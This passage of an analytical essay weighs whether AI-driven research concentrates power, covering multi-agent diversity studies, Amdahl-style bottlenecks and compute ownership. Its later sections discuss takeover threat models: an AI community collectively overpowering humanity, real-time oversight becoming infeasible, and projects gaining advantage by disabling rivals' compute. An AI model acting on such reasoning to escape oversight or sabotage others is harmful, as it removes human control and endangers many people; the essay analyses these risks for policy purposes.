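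This is good evidence that a model can reason better by disagreeing with itself, but weaker evidence that conversation is the reason. The researchers selected the surprise pattern from many candidates, and a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results much more often, and in the study's own statistical model, checking and similar habits account for a little over a fifth of the gain. These interventions also all used small models on fairly simple tasks, so Evans and colleagues go too far when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models.

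Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among a group or one mind imitating a discussion. The distinction hardly matters for questions about power, because whoever controls the model controls all the voices it produces, and considering several points of view does not divide that control.

The historical examples are also compatible with concentrated power. Bureaucracy made states more capable than any official, and it helped rulers tax and conscript millions of people. Evans and colleagues point out that a corporation or state can act as a unit that no individual member fully controls. They also want governments and companies to use AI systems to check each other's AI systems, and branches of government to do the same. For example, a labour department's AI could look for discrimination in a company's hiring software. Such checks would be unnecessary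 if plural intelligence always kept power divided.

### The case for truly different models

Singer and Garzino Demo would not count a debate inside one model as a diverse group. If the training data left out a particular chemical interaction, every critic the model simulates will probably miss it. They make the same objection to mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to different parts of one network, because one training process shapes all the parts.

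Most researchers once blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be correct, and published strong evidence for it in 1984. The idea might have disappeared in a group whose members all reasoned alike.

Singer and Garzino Demo suggest three ways to make AI agents differ: adding randomness to a model's answers, giving copies different roles (such as economist and political theorist), and using models with different training data and designs. They expect the last to produce the least similar mistakes. They also recommend letting some groups work separately, so that a cautious manager cannot end a risky line of research too early.

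If they are right, innovation needs several kinds of mind, but one company could assemble them by training different models, downloading open-weight ones and paying for access to its rivals'. The expense would favour the richest companies. At the invented price used earlier, $10 billion per model, five different models would cost $50 billion. A company might also find it hard to make its own models differ, since the same staff would choose the data and methods for all of them. If it relied on rivals' models instead, the rivals could cut it off. That possibility gives the rest of the world some leverage, but less than the phrase "many, not one" suggests.

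### How groups of AI agents perform

Models from different companies often fail on the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 17, or about 5%. Some of the 17 may reflect mistakes in the answer key rather than real failures. If the models' errors were independent and each model failed half the time, the chance that all 67 would fail on a given problem would be less than one in a hundred billion billion. Choosing among the models' answers cannot help with a problem that all of them get wrong, and Chen found that combinations rarely beat the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the more accurate two models are, the more often they agree when both are wrong. A market with many owners may therefore contain fewer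 independent agents than it appears to.

Copies of the same model are even more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, start from a standard formula for the number of independent opinions in a group:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

ρ (rho) measures how closely agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. Thirty agents are equivalent to about eight independent ones if ρ is 0.1, but only two if it is 0.5. In experiments, thirty copies of a small model that debated hard multiple-choice questions produced hardly more variety than one copy. On difficult arithmetic problems, thirty copies were equivalent to about six independent agents when they did not see one another's answers, and fewer than two when they did.

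Mixing different models sometimes helps a lot. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. But in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse than teams made up only of the better model in six of eight comparisons, once by 25 percentage points. A weak partner may hold back a stronger one. Both studies used models far smaller than today's best.

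The way a group shares its work also matters. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini a set of optimisation problems, and each model did best on at least one. When the models read one another's complete solutions, their next attempts became more alike within a single round. But most of the measured benefit of mixing models came from one problem. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that picking one agent's answer beat blending the answers in all 42 tasks tested. Diversity seems to help when there is a reliable way to recognise the best answer. That may also explain how the cheap, varied models in *Redefining the Pareto Frontier with AWX* (2026) matched or beat the best single model on nine tests at about a third of the cost, since the system relied on them only when they passed a check on their agreement.

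Even identical copies of an AI can work like a research community when they have a good test of success. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked up to 48 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 to make a fragile quantum state more robust by widening the energy gap that protects it. The copies had no manager or assigned roles. They shared ideas on a message board, and a physics program tested every proposal. For one starting design, the best swarm widened the gap by a factor of 10.8, while six copies working alone widened it by factors of 1.1 to 3.2.

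In one swarm of 18 copies of the same model, one copy found a small improvement, another nearly doubled it, and a third combined discoveries from six copies. Each copy in a swarm used fewer tokens than a copy working alone, but the swarm had many more copies. This suggests that a group doesn't need different models to make progress, but the evidence isn't decisive because GPT-6 Astra, another company's model, had proposed the family of designs that the swarm searched. One laboratory directed the whole effort, even though it used another company's model.

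Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI groups to avoid most of the friction in human teams, often with negligible extra computing. So far the overhead has often been large. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 set-ups, with equal computing budgets, and found that coordination overhead ranged from 58% to 515%. In financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, teams with a central coordinator did 81% better than single agents. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, teams whose agents worked separately did 70% worse. By one measure of the extra work that errors caused, teams without central checking amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with it 4.4 times, though the rate of failed tasks differed much less.

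Larger groups also have more people or agents to keep informed. Eight agents form 28 possible pairs, 32 form 496, and 10,000 form about 50 million. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) studied software projects with 1 to 32 agents and found that each agent usually used the fewest tokens when there were about eight. This doesn't show that eight is the best size, because total token use kept rising as agents were added and the experiment didn't measure the quality of the software.

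The difficulty of coordinating many agents is a reason to doubt that a company with ten times as many agents will do ten times as much research. It does not clearly help the company's rivals, because the rest of the world is an even larger group, with no central coordinator and many members who hide their results from one another. A single chain of command could therefore be an advantage in work that needs close coordination, while independent groups may do better when nobody knows which approach will succeed.

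### A community of AIs that leaves people behind

People outside large companies can also run swarms. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic and told them to make progress, without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced so much research that the two researchers estimated they would need months to review it all. They argue that no single company can control how fast this happens, because anyone with access to the models can do the same. That makes a distributed takeoff more likely, but people could also lose track of what their own agents are doing.

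Hall had described a much larger version of this problem in *Engineering Utopia*, a workshop talk at AGI-08, a 2008 conference on general AI. He thought that an AI would do best as a member of a community, for the trade reasons given earlier. But if AIs think faster than people, they can also share ideas much faster. In his scenario, which *Disjunctive AI scenarios* quotes, the community grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to that of about 5 billion in ten years.

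That is one doubling every seven months. If growth were steady, the community would be equivalent to about 12 million people after five years, less than the population of the largest cities. It would reach about 450 million after eight years, after growing more than tenfold in the last two. People who judged the danger by the community's size might see little reason to worry until late.

Sotala imagines a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person. If a similar mind could do a task in what feels like an hour, waiting for a person to do it would feel like a month and a half. Comparative advantage usually gives even a less productive partner something to sell, but the simple version of the theory leaves out delay. If an AI could save $10 by hiring a person, but waiting for the result would hold up work worth $50, it would do better to hire another AI. People could still sell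 physical work, such as manufacturing, until machines took that over. One of Sotala's readers thought that slow physical processes might stretch a takeoff over several decades.

No AI in this scenario gains a decisive strategic advantage over all the others, so the argument's conclusion could be true. But the AIs as a group could gain such an advantage over humanity. In the late nineteenth century, several European states competed for territory in Africa and none dominated the rest, yet their rivalry did not keep most African states independent.

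A community without a leader can also change direction quickly. Hall warned that a "cultural revolution" could spread through a network of AIs in minutes, and he thought real-time human oversight was infeasible. If many of the AIs are built on similar models, they may make the same mistake at the same time, even when they work for different owners.

Competition between AIs could still protect people if the AIs remained loyal to different users. Someone who tried to seize power would then face many others with comparable AI help. Another of Sotala's readers suggested that a network of specialised AIs could act as a police force and stop any dangerous system before it got ahead. This network might prevent one AI from taking over, but it would protect humanity from the other AIs only if people could still direct it.

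## What stays scarce when knowledge is cheap

An AI that knew all of science would still need experiments, computing power and someone to decide what to work on. If these stayed scarce, they might keep innovation spread across many organisations, as narrow expertise does now. But if one company or government came to own most of these resources, their scarcity might concentrate innovation instead.

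### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a project 100 times as fast as people did, and the other 10% takes as long as before. A project that took 100 days now takes 10.9, so it goes about 9 times as fast. Even if the AI's part took no time at all, the project would still take 10 days, so it can never go more than 10 times as fast. The unchanged part is a *bottleneck*, a step that limits the pace of the whole however fast the other steps become. Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law:

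speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share goes.

| Share of work AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A shared bottleneck keeps competitors close together. Suppose two projects have each automated 90% of their research, and the leader's AI works 200 times as fast as people while the rival's works 100 times as fast. The leader's research overall is only about 4% faster, because people still do the remaining 10% in both projects. If the leader instead automates 99% while the rival stays at 90%, and both AIs work 100 times as fast as people, the leader's research goes more than five times as fast as the rival's. A project therefore gains a much larger lead by being the first to remove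 a bottleneck than by having a somewhat better AI.

### Benjamin Jones's model of AI in research

Amdahl's law ignores the fact that a laboratory can move money from one task to another. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for this. In his model, the pace of research depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The rate of progress is proportional to

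(average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

where r is the output at each task. The exponent θ, which had another meaning in his 2009 model, sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ were 1, this would be an ordinary average, and brilliant work on one task could make up for poor work on another. When θ is below zero, the weakest tasks matter most. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, the kind of average in Amdahl's law.

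Jones and a co-author had earlier estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But they compared human teams with different members, so the figure may not hold for teams of people and AI.

If AI improves and also takes over more tasks, the pace of research rises by a factor of

[ρ × (1 − s) + (s / γ) × (1 − ρ × (1 − γ)) × λ^(−b)]^(−1/b)

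Some of these letters had other meanings earlier. Here, s is the share of the research budget now spent on machines, γ is the share of tasks machines now do, ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people keep, λ is how many times more productive machines become, and b is θ/(θ − 1).

Jones works through a case in which machines take a third of the budget and do half the tasks, and θ is −1. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do but took over no others, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the human tasks, it would go 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90%, 225 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, they would have to take over slightly more than half of what researchers do now, however intelligent they are.

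The figure of 225 is far above anything in the table because the laboratory saves money as well as time. The tasks left to people used to take up a fifteenth of the budget and cause a fifteenth of the delay. By Amdahl's law, making everything else instant would make research 15 times as fast. But everything else is now almost free too, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks and do them 15 times as fast, which makes research 225 times as fast overall (15 × 15).

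This works only if the laboratory can hire 15 times as many people for those tasks without driving up their pay. Jones assumes that wages stay the same, which is reasonable for one laboratory but not for the whole world, because the supply of experienced experimenters is limited. A rich project could get past a human bottleneck by hiring scarce workers away from everyone else, which would also slow its rivals.

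### Whether the last bottleneck is human insight

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that the part AI cannot speed up is human judgment. In his model, a task consists of E decisions. A share ν (nu) of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't predict what the person wants. The person has to make those decisions, check the AI's work and correct its mistakes:

human effort = (ν + c) × E

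where c is the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up the work. Better AI lowers ν and c, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort, unless the AI can do all of it alone. Liang concludes that AI will greatly speed up the use of existing knowledge but not discovery at the frontier.

Mathematics has since provided a severe test, because the steps of an original proof are about as novel as decisions can be. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of related results. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and that an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The model found the proofs to problems that people had posed.

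Liang had argued that automatic checking would not remove the need for human input, because the ability to recognise a correct answer does not supply the answer. In mathematics, however, an AI can make many attempts and keep the one that passes, and a short statement of the problem is enough to guide thousands of later decisions. Liang acknowledges that his conclusion could fail for tasks with this structure, though he expected human effort to fall less than it did. The work left for people in such cases is mostly choosing problems, and choosing 4,000 from the literature is much less work than solving them.

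The human share is also shrinking in AI research, where judgment matters more. AI systems can in some situations predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). At Anthropic, the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People were still a severe bottleneck. Even if that 26% had once taken 26% of the time and now took none, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. But the share changed so much in five months that it is a poor basis for predicting a permanent limit.

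Even where Liang is right, a front-runner might not need much human effort. If AI cut the human effort per decision to a hundredth, a company with 1,000 researchers could direct as much work as 100,000 researchers could before.

### Research that fits inside a computer

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that if reasoning were plentiful, the limits on science would be the choice of questions, access to the physical world, reliable evidence, and institutions with the authority to act on it. He expects the change to come first in mathematics and software, where a computer can both produce an idea and test it.

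One sign of this is a public table of the largest known networks that satisfy certain limits on their connections. By 7 October 2026, people had broken records 192 times that year, across 80 of the table's 126 entries. DeBardeleben does not claim that AI caused the whole increase, because the historical data are incomplete.

He contrasts this with an imagined search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow them to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make but has enough instrument time to test only two. If the agents proposed a million compositions, the two chosen for testing might be better, but the laboratory could still test only two.

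In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) divides innovation into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing something and testing it. In drug development, AI has sped up design, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. If design took two years and trials took ten, instant design would make the whole process only 1.2 times as fast. In software, all four stages, including testing, happen on a computer, so an AI can repeat them thousands of times.

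A front-runner would therefore probably gain its first large advantages in fields such as hacking and code-breaking. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way, for example in cyberspace. They also point out that defenders in cyberspace can work at the speed of AI. Biology is more worrying because physical bottlenecks can slow a defender more than an attacker. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

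### Weak links and running out of ideas

Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate. Jones calls such limiting tasks weak links. In one of his illustrative calculations, described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19%.

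Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, simulate how this might develop. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These forecasts are about income, which is an imperfect guide to power. For example, being able to read every government's messages could make a country more powerful while adding almost nothing to its output.

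Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that AI is unlikely to improve itself rapidly to a level far beyond human intelligence. One reason he gives is that a single bottleneck, a step that is hard to improve, such as building chip factories, could slow the whole process. Another is that good ideas become harder to find, as Bloom and his co-authors had found in several industries. In the United States, $1 billion of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

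Thorstad accepts that AI would handle large amounts of knowledge well, and so might escape the burden of knowledge. But easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. This helps followers, because they are still collecting easier results when the leader reaches the hard problems.

But harder problems might not stop Bostrom's feedback loop. Chan and colleagues describe the balance between the two with a number, r. Once AI does all the research, progress in AI accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The data are limited, but they suggest that Thorstad's argument needs the bottlenecks as well as the harder ideas.

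### The case for a century of progress in a decade

The research organisation Forethought makes the opposing case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). It estimates that for a century of technological progress to happen in ten years, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. It rounds this up to 1,000-fold, then multiplies by ten to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment, giving 10,000-fold. In its conservative scenario, once AI does as much research as people do, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which is a thousand times the growth required.

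The extra factor of ten is the weakest step. If a fifth of the work could not go any faster, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to five times, so more thinking could not produce a century of progress in a decade. Forethought expects researchers to get around such limits. They could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful experiments, reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and eventually have robots run the rest.

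Forethought also argues that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not determine the overall rate. Suppose nine of ten equally important fields speed up 100-fold and the tenth does not change. The ordinary average speedup is about 90-fold, and the harmonic mean is about 9-fold. Forethought has the ordinary average in mind, while Benjamin and Charles Jones think the economy behaves more like the harmonic mean.

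Which average is right depends on what the progress is for. A fleet of robot soldiers needs advances in batteries, motors, materials and software, so the slowest of these could delay it. A project that can gain power through one digital field does not have to wait for the other nine. The weak-link argument is therefore strong against the kind of project Hanson imagined, which has to be better than the world at nearly everything, but much weaker if one field is enough.

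### Who owns the computing power

Scarce inputs spread power when a project has to keep getting them from others who can refuse. This is the part of Hall's trade argument that would still hold if AI knew everything. A drug company, for example, can't own all the patients, hospitals and regulators it needs for a clinical trial. But if a project can own an input, scarcity increases the advantage of whoever has the most of it.

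Computing power is the clearest example of what would stay scarce. If every project had a model that knew all of science, the number of copies each project could run would depend mainly on its computers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers on the computing power it already has.

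Ownership of AI computing power is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI says Google had the most because it designs many of its own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding chips smuggled past American export controls.

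The companies that develop the leading models are a partly different group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of them used in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
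| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and all five labs together probably used less than half. If a company's share of new ideas matched its share of computing power, the earlier formula for a company that keeps its ideas secret would give OpenAI a lead of four to six months after three years. Even if nobody leaked or rediscovered its ideas, as the formula assumes, that lead would be at the lower end of what Kokotajlo thought might be decisive.

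OpenAI and Anthropic also rent almost all their computers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google is also one of Anthropic's main competitors. A company that tried to dominate the world with rented computers would need its suppliers not to notice or not to object. Google depends less on suppliers because it owns its computers and develops its own models.

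Even Google depends on others for new chips. Charles Jones cites the machines that ASML builds for chip factories as an example of a weak link, and notes that suppliers of weak links can earn high returns. But a supplier loses most of its influence over a chip once the chip is delivered. A project that already had enough chips could do without ASML for several years, whereas a company that rents its computers could lose access to them overnight.

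### How much computing power limits research

Computing power matters most if clever researchers can't make up for a shortage of it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether they can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution from how much computing power the companies used per employee as the price of computing fell relative to wages. A value above 1 means extra researchers can largely replace missing computing power, and a value near zero means they can replace almost none of it.

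Whitfill and Wu's simplest model gives an estimate of 2.58. But experiments at the scale of the largest models need more computing power as those models grow. When Whitfill and Wu account for how many such experiments a company can run, the estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither estimate is conclusive, because they had only 27 observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

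If the first figure is right, a company with slightly better AI researchers could pull far ahead of its rivals using the computers it already has. If the second is right, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for computer time. That would make a runaway lead less likely, but whoever owned the most computers would have a steady advantage that rivals could not overcome just by learning the leader's secrets.

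A government might gain a much larger share of AI computing power than any company could buy. The five largest owners are all American, so if the United States took control of their computers, it would have about 2.4 times as much as everyone else combined. Some of those computers are in other countries, and many now run search engines, advertising and services for customers, so the government could not switch them all to research at once. Forethought recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries, and ensuring many parties have access to the best AI.

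Governments also own some of the physical inputs that DeBardeleben expects to stay scarce. America's nuclear weapons laboratories have classified data and technical records that nobody could assemble elsewhere. If progress in weapons depends on inputs like these, abundant reasoning would help the few states that have them more than it would help a company that has only a model.

A project can also benefit from damaging a weak link it does not own. Charles Jones warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain. Liang's model supports the same conclusion, since attacks often rely on existing knowledge, which AI can use without human insight. If a project with an eighth of the world's computing power disabled half of everyone else's, its share would rise to 22% without any new chips. Its rivals could attack its data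 centres in return, and these would be easy to find if the project's advantage depended on a few very large buildings.
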